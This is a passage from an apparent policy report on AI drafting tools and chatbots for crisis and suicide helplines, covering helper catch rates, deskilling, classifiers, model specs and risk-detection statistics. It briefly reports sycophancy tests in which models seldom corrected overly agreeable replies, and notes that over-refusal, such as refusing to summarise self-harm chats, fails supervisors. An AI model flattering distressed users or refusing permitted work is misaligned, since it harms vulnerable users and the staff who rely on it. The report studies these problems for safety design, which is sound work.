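| 30% | 1.4% | 140 | 40 more |

With these inputs, drafts are safer only when helpers catch more than half of the faults. In general, *c* must exceed 1 − *h*/*p*, where *h* is the rate of faulty messages when helpers write unaided.

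A better model makes this condition easier to meet. If only 0.5% of drafts had a serious fault, drafts would be safer than unaided helpers even if nobody read them. But it is harder for helpers to stay alert for rare faults. A helper who receives 40 drafts a shift would get a seriously faulty one about once every five shifts, and might well have stopped looking by then. A service should therefore measure the catch rate again whenever the model changes.

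The calculation assumes that editing adds no new faults, but a helper may add one by deleting a question about suicide. If edits introduced a serious fault into 0.3% of messages, helpers would have to catch more than 65% of the model's faults to break even.

There are few real measurements of *c*. One comes from *For the record*, a review of software that produces clinical notes by speech recognition. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a catch rate of about 88%. The rate is probably lower in a crisis chat. A clinician can check a note against a conversation they took part in, but a counsellor has no correct reply to compare a draft with. Clinicians in simulations also spent an average of four and a half minutes editing each note, while counsellors on the Dutch helpline replied in about 45 seconds. The review adds that omissions may be especially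 hard to catch.

An average catch rate can also hide the most dangerous faults. Suppose that half of the serious faults are obvious, such as a wrong phone number, and helpers catch 90% of them. Suppose they catch only 10% of the other half, which are mistakes the helpers would also make, such as answering "Nobody would notice if I wasn't here" with advice to get some rest. A volunteer who thinks this advice is kind and sensible won't delete it. The average catch rate is 50%, but 90% of the faulty messages that reach users contain a mistake the helper would also make.

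An unaided volunteer might have sent something similar, so the draft may not have made those replies worse. But the service can't count the helper as a second safeguard against such mistakes. It needs someone with different training, such as a supervisor, to catch them.

### When people improve on the model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences in standard deviations, as the Therabot results do.

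People with AI did clearly better than people alone (0.64) but slightly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). A helpline that has already decided to keep its volunteers will care most about the comparison with people alone, which is encouraging. The comparison with the better of the two matters more to someone choosing between a helper tool and a direct chatbot, because adding a person to a good model doesn't automatically improve the result.

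When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone (0.46). When the AI was better, people who used it did worse than the AI alone (−0.54), though still better than people without it.

One experiment used the same screen and equally accurate AI for two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI did so 73% of the time, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone managed only 55% and the AI again 73%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it often overrule the AI when it is right.

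A new volunteer is probably closer to the hotel-review case, likely to gain from the tool but poorly placed to overrule it.

The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the type of task. It led to losses when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and to a possible gain when they created something (0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This modestly supports giving helpers hints rather than finished drafts, because writing a reply with a hint is creating something, while accepting or rejecting a draft is mostly making a choice.

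Vendors may offer to show the model's confidence or an explanation beside each suggestion. Neither made a significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, so a commissioner shouldn't accept either as a substitute for measuring the catch rate.

These findings apply to counselling only as a general warning. About 85% of the results concerned choices among set options, and the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they largely predate today's language models. The results also varied greatly between experiments.

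Even trained readers may find little to object to in a model's therapy writing. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) asked 54 experienced clinicians to rate replies to five invented patients with persistent physical symptoms. Each patient had one reply from a therapist and one from a 2024 Llama model. The clinicians rated the two sets of replies almost equally for overall quality (3.96 out of 5 for the therapists' and 4.00 for the model's). They correctly identified the model's replies 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

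The clinicians' written comments described the model's replies as polished but generic, sometimes too sympathetic and not challenging enough. A helper checking one message at a time could easily miss these faults, because each sentence is fine and the problem only becomes clear after several replies. The clinicians rated replies but didn't have to decide whether to send them, so the study doesn't show how often a helper would catch such faults.

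### What experts noticed in peer supporters' chats

The closest evidence to real peer support comes from Singapore. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, had 12 trained peer supporters each chat with a simulated distressed client for about half an hour. After each client message, GPT-4o offered three complete replies: an open question, an expression of empathy, and some reassurance or guidance. Six mental-health professionals then watched recordings of the chats.

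Judging by how they used the suggestions, the peer supporters were clearly in control. Nine of the 12 used them, with an average adoption rate of 29%. They reworded a suggestion 21 times, combined several 9 times and sent one unchanged only 6 times.

The professionals still found serious problems. The peer supporters had tried to avoid giving advice, but the professionals repeatedly saw them give it too early, often before they had understood the problem. In one chat, the client wrote of wanting to "escape from all these", which can be a sign of risk. The professionals thought moving to solutions without exploring the distress was a critical weakness at moments like this.

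Some of the suggestions had the same weakness. The professionals noticed prompts that offered solutions before acknowledging the client's feelings, and one that could have trivialized the client's worries by calling a difficulty "part of growing". A peer supporter who tends to give advice too early is unlikely to remove a prompt that makes the same mistake.

In several chats, peer supporters also failed to use suggestions that the professionals thought were better than the supporters' own replies. This happened partly because suggestions sometimes appeared after the supporter had already written or sent a reply. The catch-rate formula doesn't count good suggestions that a helper ignores, so a service that looks only at caught faults would miss this problem.

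Sim and colleagues don't treat the professionals' view as the only correct one. Peer support has different aims from therapy, and a short personal story or practical advice that a counsellor would avoid may be what a peer supporter has to offer. A service therefore has to decide which faults are serious before it can measure how many its helpers catch. Peer supporters and clinicians should make that decision together. They may disagree about advice, but they should agree more easily that no one may overlook a possible sign of suicide risk.

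One professional found a peer supporter's messages so scripted that they wondered whether the supporter was an AI planted as a test. Together with the clinicians' 63% in Lamm and colleagues' study, this suggests that a supervisor can't tell from a transcript how much the model wrote, so the software has to record it.

This study is more relevant to helplines than the others, but it is small, and the supporters' task was easier than real helpline work. The client was a program that cooperated readily, each supporter had one chat at a time, and no real user received the replies. Supporters handling three or four chats at once with people in distress would probably have less time for careful rewording.

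### Information lost between helper and model

A model can have the right answer and still not help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK were given written medical scenarios and asked to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

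When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. They were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

Some people never gave the models all the relevant information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. As a result, the models suggested a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations.

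More information was lost when the models replied to participants. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct. The conditions participants chose from them were hardly more likely to be right. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

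Most helper tools avoid some of the first loss because the software sends the model the whole chat. The loss remains a problem on phone lines, in look-up tools where a peer worker types in a summary, and wherever volunteers use ChatGPT unofficially.

The second loss can affect any helper tool. If a suggestion contains two sympathetic phrases, a breathing exercise and a question about suicide, a hurried helper may send only the breathing exercise. The tool should show a safety question first and separately, so that the helper has to decide deliberately whether to ask it.

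The trial's results apply only partly to counselling. Participants were deciding for themselves, had no training in interviewing and were not in any real danger. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users, who did much better and whose results barely predicted how real people would perform. A vendor who has tested a helper tool only with simulated helpers has therefore not shown that real helpers can use it.

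### Losing the skill to check

Judging a draft takes much the same skill as writing a reply. If helpers lose that skill by relying on the tool, they will also catch fewer of its mistakes. More than half of the counsellors interviewed at the Indian hotline worried about this.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, August 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. It compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

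*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain it.

The study doesn't prove that the software caused the drop, because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centres, but by very different amounts. The doctors found slightly more cancers afterwards (8 compared with 6), but these numbers are too small to mean much. An editorial about another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results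 a "reassuring signal". *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

The study has limited relevance to counselling, because spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual task, while a conversation draws on many skills that a helper also uses outside work. But the experienced doctors already had the skill before the software arrived. A volunteer who has used drafts since their first shift may never develop the equivalent skill, and a before-and-after comparison wouldn't detect this because there would be no decline to measure.

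### Responsibility without real control

In another invented case, a volunteer has three chats open, and each user sends a message about once a minute. The volunteer has about 20 seconds to read each message, read the model's draft reply, compare them and decide whether to approve the draft. At the end of a long shift, the volunteer approves a draft that overlooks a hint of suicide, and the log records that a trained person reviewed and approved it.

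The service chose the tool, the number of chats and the length of the training, and the vendor chose how the drafts appear. The volunteer controlled only the last 20 seconds. If the investigation goes no further than the volunteer, the service has shifted the blame onto them, and the next volunteer will face the same conditions.

Someone might object that helpers will stop checking if they can't be blamed. But a service can hold them responsible for what they were able to do. A useful question is whether a competent colleague with the same training, information and workload would probably have caught the fault. If a helper with a single open chat sent a long draft two seconds after it appeared, the answer is probably yes. If most colleagues miss the same fault in practice, the service needs to change the tool or the working conditions. (Who is legally liable is a separate matter, which "Meeting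 the legal rules" covers.)

Helpers also need permission to disagree with the tool's drafts. A service that sets targets for how many drafts they accept, or treats slow replies as poor performance, discourages the checks it relies on. Any helper should be able to turn the tool off during a chat without giving a reason.

### Designing a check that works

Novices should start with hints rather than drafts, so that they still write each reply and keep practising. A professional in Sim and colleagues' study warned that novices might adopt suggestions uncritically unless their training covers how to adapt or reject them. A service could offer drafts once a helper has caught most of the faulty ones in practice chats.

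**The helper should write a first attempt before seeing the model's suggestion**, so that they have something to compare it with. The attempt can be a rough reply or just the reply's main purpose, such as "ask whether she means suicide". Some of the Singapore peer supporters used suggestions to evaluate replies they had already written. The attempt should be short, because a user in crisis is waiting for the answer.

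**A service can test helpers with deliberately faulty drafts.** A clinician writes these and mixes them with ordinary drafts in practice chats, where no real user can receive them. The faults should include missed signs of risk and missing questions as well as obvious errors. The share of faulty drafts that helpers stop or correct estimates *c*. Helpers should know that the service does this, but not which drafts are faulty.

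A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often helpers catch faults. If they catch 35 of 50 planted faults, or 70%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 56% to 81%. That whole range is above the 50% threshold from the invented figures used earlier, but part of it is below the 65% one. Combining results from many helpers is better than grading each person on five drafts. People also tend to be more careful when they know they are practising, so they may catch fewer faults in live chats (see "Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards").

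**Limits on simultaneous chats.** A service can use the same practice sessions to measure the catch rate with one, two and three chats open, then set the limit below the number at which the rate drops too far. As soon as a user mentions suicide, the helper should be able to pass all other chats to colleagues.

Regular shifts or practice chats without the tool's suggestions keep up helpers' skills and show whether those skills are slipping. They also prepare the service for software failures. Helpers need feedback on this practice. Sim and colleagues cite a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors, in which practice without feedback could lead them to express less empathy.

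**Helpers should be able to reach a supervisor quickly.** A supervisor is the best protection against mistakes that the model and the helper share, provided the supervisor has more training than the helper and isn't managing a full set of chats. The supervisor should be able to read the conversation and see which words came from the model.

Researchers have tested only some of these measures, and mostly in part:

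| Measure | Main failure it addresses | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hints before drafts for novices | Automation bias, deskilling | In part: trials compared hints with no tool, but not with drafts |
| First attempt before the suggestion | Automation bias | In part: HAILEY worked on replies that supporters had already begun, but its trial didn't isolate this feature |
| Planted faulty drafts | Unknown catch rate | Not in the helper-tool studies |
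| Limit on simultaneous chats | Haste | Not in the helper-tool studies; Sim and colleagues allowed one chat at a time |
| Practice without the tool | Deskilling | In part: a randomised study covered practice with feedback, but not whether it prevents deskilling |
| Supervisor within reach | Too little training, shared mistakes | Not as a way to raise the catch rate |
| Confidence scores or explanations | Automation bias | Yes, mostly outside counselling: no significant effect on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis |

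Planted drafts should come first despite the lack of trials, because they cost little and let a service test whether the other measures work for its own helpers. If the catch rate stays below the break-even point after several changes, the service should turn off drafts and return to hints.

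## Setting limits on what the model may say and do

A helper who catches 70% of faulty drafts still lets 30% through, and a direct chatbot has no helper to catch any. Both kinds of tool therefore need several policy controls, since every control has gaps. These controls range from a written statement of the service's purpose to software that blocks a reply.

The same control can also affect a helper and a user very differently. If a model refuses to draft a reply about suicide, a volunteer can ask a supervisor, but a user who is refused an answer may have nobody else to ask. A helper tool can therefore refuse often, while a chatbot that speaks to users directly should always offer a way to reach a person when it refuses.

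### Scope and standing instructions

The written scope is a short document that states who the service is for, what the model may do and what it must leave to people. It should give the model a narrow role. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested how the chatbot Claude handles sensitive topics that teenagers raise. It concluded that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. A model with only one of these jobs has fewer chances to choose wrongly.

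Without a written scope, users have to set the limits themselves. The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed often managed the risks on their own, and the researchers ask whether companies and regulators should do this instead. But someone in crisis can still message a tool whose scope excludes crises, so software and staff have to enforce the scope.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the software gives the model before each conversation. It turns the scope into directions, such as never to suggest a diagnosis. OpenAI ranks instructions in its Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users have the least authority. Users can still override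 some of the model's default behaviour, as the AI commentator Zvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. An operator whose service depends on a default should therefore write it into the system prompt.

In a helper tool, the model should act on the helper's requests and treat the user's messages only as material to read. The software has to label who wrote what, or the model may treat something the user wrote as an instruction.

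Instructions make good replies more likely but don't guarantee them. The general models that Moore and colleagues tested still gave inappropriate replies even when their instructions summarised good therapeutic practice. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the latest Model Spec.

### Vetted material

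Retrieval controls where the model gets its facts. The software searches a set of approved documents, such as PeerCoPilot's vetted database, passes the closest matches to the model and instructs it to answer from them. This works well for questions about phone numbers, opening hours and the service's own procedures.

The model can still garble a passage, or fall back on its training when the search finds nothing useful. A volunteer with the original passage on screen can spot this, but a user usually can't. A direct chatbot should therefore copy contact details straight from the database, without letting the model rewrite them. Retrieval also does little to improve the model's judgement, because users can't look up in an approved document what someone means by "Nobody would notice if I wasn't here".

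### Classifiers and fixed replies

A classifier is a separate program, often a small model, that labels text. An input classifier checks the user's messages for signs of risk, and an output classifier checks the model's reply before anyone reads it. A classifier that reads one message at a time works the same way on the five-hundredth message as on the first, but it misses risk that only becomes clear over several messages.

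Adding a second classifier may help less than it seems. If each classifier misses 10% of dangerous messages and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But if both miss the same indirectly worded messages, nearly 10% do.

Labeling a message as risky protects the user only if the software or a person acts on the label. In the Raine case, court filings show that ChatGPT flagged hundreds of the boy's messages for self-harm content but never ended a session or alerted anyone, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits*. Ending the session might have left him more alone, so the better response is usually to bring in a person.

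False alarms also cost more in a direct chatbot. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 200 harmless messages a day. In a helper tool, 200 warnings at five seconds each take up about 17 minutes of volunteers' time. In a direct chatbot, they interrupt 200 conversations with a crisis message, and some of those users will feel misunderstood and leave. A helper tool can therefore use a more sensitive setting, though volunteers who dismiss dozens of pointless warnings each shift may start dismissing all of them. ("Detecting suicide risk and passing it to a person" covers accuracy.)

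When a classifier detects a crisis, the software can send a fixed reply that a clinician has written in advance. Purohit and Heuer describe scripted chatbots as less error-prone, because they don't compose new responses, but also as repetitive. Repetition is a problem in a crisis because someone who has just ignored a helpline number is unlikely to call when the same message appears again. The next fixed reply could ask what makes calling difficult, or offer a text service. In a helper tool, the fixed text goes only to the volunteer, as a reminder to ask directly about suicide and call a supervisor.

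### Time, age and model version

Time limits are meant to reduce dependence and the risks of very long conversations. A direct chatbot can suggest a break or end the conversation after an hour, but it shouldn't end it when someone has just mentioned suicide. A time limit also can't stop the user from opening another chatbot. In a helper tool, the limit can apply only to the model, for example as a cap on drafts per chat, while the volunteer continues the conversation.

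Age limits mostly rely on what people say about themselves. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes how the company enforces a minimum age of 18 on Claude.ai, its app for the chatbot Claude. Users confirm their age when they sign up. If someone later mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A 15-year-old who never mentions their age in a conversation may get past these checks, although Anthropic was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor.

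A service also has to plan what to do when it learns that a user is 15. If a direct chatbot shuts out a distressed teenager at night, it should at least show a youth helpline. A volunteer can pass the chat to a colleague with the right training.

Version control means that the service decides when its model changes. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI changed the tone of a model that developers access under a name ending in "latest" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). A service that used that name would have started giving different replies without changing anything itself.

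Model updates can change replies substantially. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update of 3 October 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The safest course is to use a dated version of the model and repeat the tests before moving to a new one. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, though, and a service misses any improvements until it moves. If an update changes the replies, volunteers may notice the difference in their drafts, but the operator of a direct chatbot may learn of it only from complaints.

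### Who is asking

A volunteer sometimes needs facts about danger that shouldn't go to a user at risk. For example, if a user says she has already hurt herself, the volunteer may ask the model how serious the injury is. If the user typed the same question into a chatbot herself, she might be trying to find out what would harm her more, and the wording alone wouldn't show who was asking.

Users also ask on behalf of others. "My friend says she wants to die" may be about a friend or about the person writing. A chatbot can't verify which, but it can give a reply that works in both cases by explaining how to ask the friend directly about suicide and whom to call, and by asking how the writer is coping. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its self-harm protocol. Its detection system also covers people who want to help someone else, so a worried friend may see the same crisis resources as a user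 at risk, which has little downside for a genuine friend.

The model can answer the volunteer's question in the same way, by telling them to treat the situation as an emergency, call the emergency services, stay in the chat and bring in a supervisor. The volunteer can act on this answer at once, and a user at risk could read it safely because it leaves out how the injury does its damage and what would make it worse. Sometimes it will lead to an ambulance that nobody needed, and that user may lose trust in the service. A supervisor who knows how to judge urgency can prevent some of these unnecessary calls.

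If a developer puts a tool labelled "for crisis volunteers" on a public web page, anyone can use it, even if they must first tick a box that says "I am a volunteer". When a user at risk opens it, the tool becomes a direct chatbot. It may be more dangerous than an ordinary one, because its developer has relaxed the limits for trained readers and may have left out the crisis messages.

A helper tool therefore needs verified accounts. The organisation should issue an account to each volunteer after training, allow access only during a shift and from inside the chat software, and close the account when the volunteer leaves. The tool also needs a supervised setting, in which someone on duty can read both the chat and the volunteer's questions to the model.

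With these protections in place, the tool can do work that would otherwise be risky, such as summarising a chat about self-harm. A tool that refuses to summarise any such chat will fail when a supervisor most needs the summary. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) allowed its models to summarise, translate or classify text about self-harm that the user had supplied, as long as they added no dangerous detail. OpenAI has since replaced that edition, so a service should check how its current model behaves.

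Answers should cover only urgent action, even for logged-in users. An account verifies someone's role but not how they are feeling, and a volunteer may be at risk on a particular night.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on 29 October 2026. This edition organises the company's rules around five values, including harm minimisation. The two companies' more specific rules and test results are more useful to someone designing a crisis service.

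**Self-harm.** ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and directs people to emergency services, helplines, professionals or someone they trust, according to FutureFive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026). Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a Trusted Contact, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person, and trained staff review the case before OpenAI alerts the contact. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* adds that OpenAI tries to finish the review within an hour and doesn't share transcripts.

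ChatGPT's crisis feature helps only people who set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find the set-up difficult. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy, though it might report imminent threats against others.

Anthropic states that Claude is not a therapist or a substitute for clinical care. When a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, Claude.ai shows a banner with helplines for the user's region, and the model continues the conversation. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* also describes a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for coping with suicidal thoughts. Common Sense Media (2026) found that the crisis resources appeared when testers signalled self-harm, and that Claude maintained its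 position when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

Anthropic describes the classifier and banner as features of its own app. An organisation that builds a service on the same model should assume it must supply its own.

**Minors.** Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude.ai, while OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT with extra protections. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists subjects that need particular care, such as self-harm, romantic role-play, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about signs of serious distress. OpenAI has also released teen-safety policies for other developers, which a small service could use as a starting point.

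ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after prolonged use. OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

Anthropic's tests of its late-2025 models show why a buyer should ask for results from conversations as well as single messages:

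| Model | Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | Appropriate handling of longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (previous generation) | 97.2% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

The longer conversations varied in severity and also tested whether the model asked clarifying questions, so they may have been harder. Anthropic ran these tests without its standing instructions, which makes them fairly relevant to an outside service that would write its own instructions. The companies' percentages aren't comparable, because each company wrote its own test and decided what counted as a good reply.

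**Emotional reliance.** OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*). Anthropic's self-harm protocol has no separate rule on reliance, but the company trains Claude to encourage users to contact people they trust.

Anthropic also tests for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. In one test, newer models took over real conversations in which older models might have been too agreeable. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, did so in 37%. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic had not selected them for bad replies. But Anthropic also sees a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, and testers sometimes found this excessive. A service that picks the warmest model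 for lonely users may get one less likely to question a user's belief that nobody would miss them.

### A sample policy for a volunteer chat service

This policy is for a hypothetical chat service for adults, with a supervisor on duty whenever it is open. The last column shows the version needed if the same model spoke to users directly. The choices are judgements, and a service should test the numbers before adopting them.

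| Function or condition | Tool for volunteers | Same model speaking to users |
|---|---|---|
| Find a local service | Allowed, from the vetted list | Allowed; the software copies contact details exactly |
| Summarise a chat | Allowed; the volunteer corrects it before a handover | Restricted to the staff member taking over, who also receives the full chat |
| Suggest a phrase or question | Allowed | Not applicable, as the model writes whole messages |
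| Write a complete reply | Restricted to volunteers who have passed a test with faulty drafts; off once suicide comes up | Restricted to listening, everyday worries and approved coping exercises; a classifier checks every reply |
| Respond to a possible suicide risk | Restricted to reminding the volunteer to ask directly and call the supervisor | Restricted to a fixed reply that asks about suicide and brings a staff member into the chat |
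| Answer questions about danger | Restricted to urgent action | Restricted to urgent action; a staff member joins |
| Diagnose, advise on medication or declare someone safe | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Give details that could help someone harm themselves | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Claim feelings or personal experience | Forbidden; volunteers may add their own | Forbidden |
| Users under 18 | The volunteer passes the chat to a colleague trained to help young people | A fixed reply gives a youth helpline; a staff member joins if there is any sign of risk |
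| Time and workload | Two chats at once, or one if suicide comes up | The chatbot offers a break or a person after 45 minutes, and never closes during an alert |
| Access | Personal account, on shift, inside the chat software | Open to adults, with no "helper" setting |
| Model version | Dated; the supervisor approves changes after new tests | Dated; a clinician approves changes after new tests |

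The two versions differ most when the software fails to detect a sign of risk. A volunteer using the helper version may still notice it, but in the direct version the model replies as if the user had an everyday worry, and no staff member joins the chat.

A chatbot that speaks to users directly also needs someone on duty whenever it is open. A service that can't afford night staff should close the chatbot overnight and show the number of a staffed helpline, although some users will probably open ChatGPT instead.

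## Detecting suicide risk and passing it to a person

Getting help to a user at risk involves noticing signs of risk in the text, judging how urgent they are, and acting on them. A service can do one of these well and fail at the others, and a vendor's accuracy figure may cover only the first.

If a woman writes "Nobody would notice if I wasn't here" at one in the morning, the first step is to recognise that sentence as a possible sign of suicide risk. The second is to judge the urgency by asking her whether she is thinking about suicide, whether she has a plan and whether she might act on it that night, because her message doesn't answer those questions. The third is to bring in a person who can help her and is available at that hour.

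*Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes an AI intake system and divides patients into three groups by urgency. Some are likely to be in a suicidal crisis within the next few hours. Others are at high enough risk for the system to alert a clinician or the supporter named in the patient's safety plan. The rest need no extra action. According to the paper, patients may not answer direct questions about suicide truthfully, so a "no" lowers the urgency but doesn't rule out risk.

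### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom a detector flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it correctly leaves alone. Neither figure tells a supervisor how likely it is that a particular alarm is true, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of users who are at risk. If the base rate is *p*, the share of alarms that are true is:

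sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Take an invented detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and suppose that two services each use it to screen 100,000 cases:

| | General chatbot, 0.15% at risk | Crisis helpline, 15.8% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 150 | 15,800 |
| Caught | 135 | 14,220 |
| Missed | 15 | 1,580 |
| False alarms | 4,993 | 4,210 |
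| Share of alarms that are true | 2.6% | 77% |

The detector raises 37 false alarms for every true one on the general chatbot, because almost nobody it screens there is at risk. More than three quarters of its alarms on the helpline are true, but it misses over a hundred times as many people there as it does on the chatbot.

The 0.15% is the October 2025 estimate for ChatGPT users mentioned earlier, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In September 2026, NPR was still relying on data from autumn 2025.

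*Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied the Vandrevala Foundation's WhatsApp helpline in India. A language model labelled 12,005 of 75,777 conversations (15.8%) as involving suicidality. The paper reports 7.0% because it divides by the total number of topic labels, and one conversation can have several.

OpenAI counted users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, while the helpline figure covers all conversations in which the client mentioned or implied suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. But the contrast in the table would remain even if ten times as many ChatGPT users were at risk, because only about 22% of the detector's alarms would then be true.

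False alarms take up staff time. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each of the general chatbot's 5,128 alarms, the total is about 427 hours. An operator that received that many alarms every week would need two or three reviewers on duty at all times.

The operator could choose a stricter setting to reduce this work. Suppose the new setting has 70% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. Alarms fall to about 604, of which 17% are true, but the detector misses 45 people at risk instead of 15. A clinician should help choose the setting because it affects how many people at risk the detector misses.

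A buyer should also ask whether the figures apply to messages, conversations or people. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, about 63% of users who send 100 harmless messages will trigger at least one false alarm.

### How well models assess risk

In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained models on transcripts from Lebanon's national lifeline. They compared the models' answers with ratings operators had recorded using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions. A call counted as high-risk if the caller had thought of a method, had some intent to act or had a specific plan.

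The researchers tested the models on 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. The best model, which worked from English translations, found 16 of the 18 and raised 6 false alarms among the other 42, for a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 86%. With so few high-risk calls, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 67% to 97%. The best model working from the original Arabic found 12 of the 18 and raised 3 false alarms.

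In the test, 30% of calls were high-risk, and about 73% of the English model's alarms were correct. If only 5% of a service's calls were high-risk, about a quarter of the alarms from a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

The models were less accurate at detecting milder suicidal thoughts like the one in the woman's sentence, such as a wish to be dead without a plan. On this task, the same two models had a sensitivity and specificity of roughly 75%. Ma and colleagues suggest that callers talk about a plan directly, while milder thoughts sound much like general distress.

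The Lebanese study also shows why a buyer shouldn't rely on overall accuracy. One small model answered "no" to every call in the high-risk test and was still right 70% of the time, because 70% of the calls were not high-risk.

All the calls lasted five to ten minutes, so the results may not hold for longer ones. At best, the models could reproduce the operators' judgement, including its mistakes. Nobody tracked which callers later attempted suicide.

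For *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people about a past experience with suicide or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse, and turned the answers into written cases. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both older models, identified the right type of risk every time.

Every case described one main type of risk, so the test couldn't measure how often the models would raise an alarm about someone who was safe. The models were less reliable at judging severity. GPT-4 agreed with participants' own ratings in 80% of the cases about suicide and self-harm, compared with 88% for partner violence and 83% for substance misuse.

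Vowels and colleagues then built a chatbot in which a second model monitored for risk and started a structured assessment. Research assistants played the users in 40 simulated cases. The chatbot asked all the required questions about suicide and self-harm, 95% of those about partner violence and 87% of those about substance misuse. When one simulated user said they felt unsafe with their partner, the chatbot switched to offering support and left part of the assessment unfinished. A person taking over that conversation would need to know which questions the chatbot had not asked.

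Models seem to be worse at judging urgency than at noticing risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots matched clinical benchmarks adequately at the extremes of risk but failed at intermediate levels. But in one of the studies it covers, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most acute cases among veterans lower than mental-health professionals did, and the least acute cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, so its recommendations had perfect sensitivity but zero specificity for identifying who needed it.

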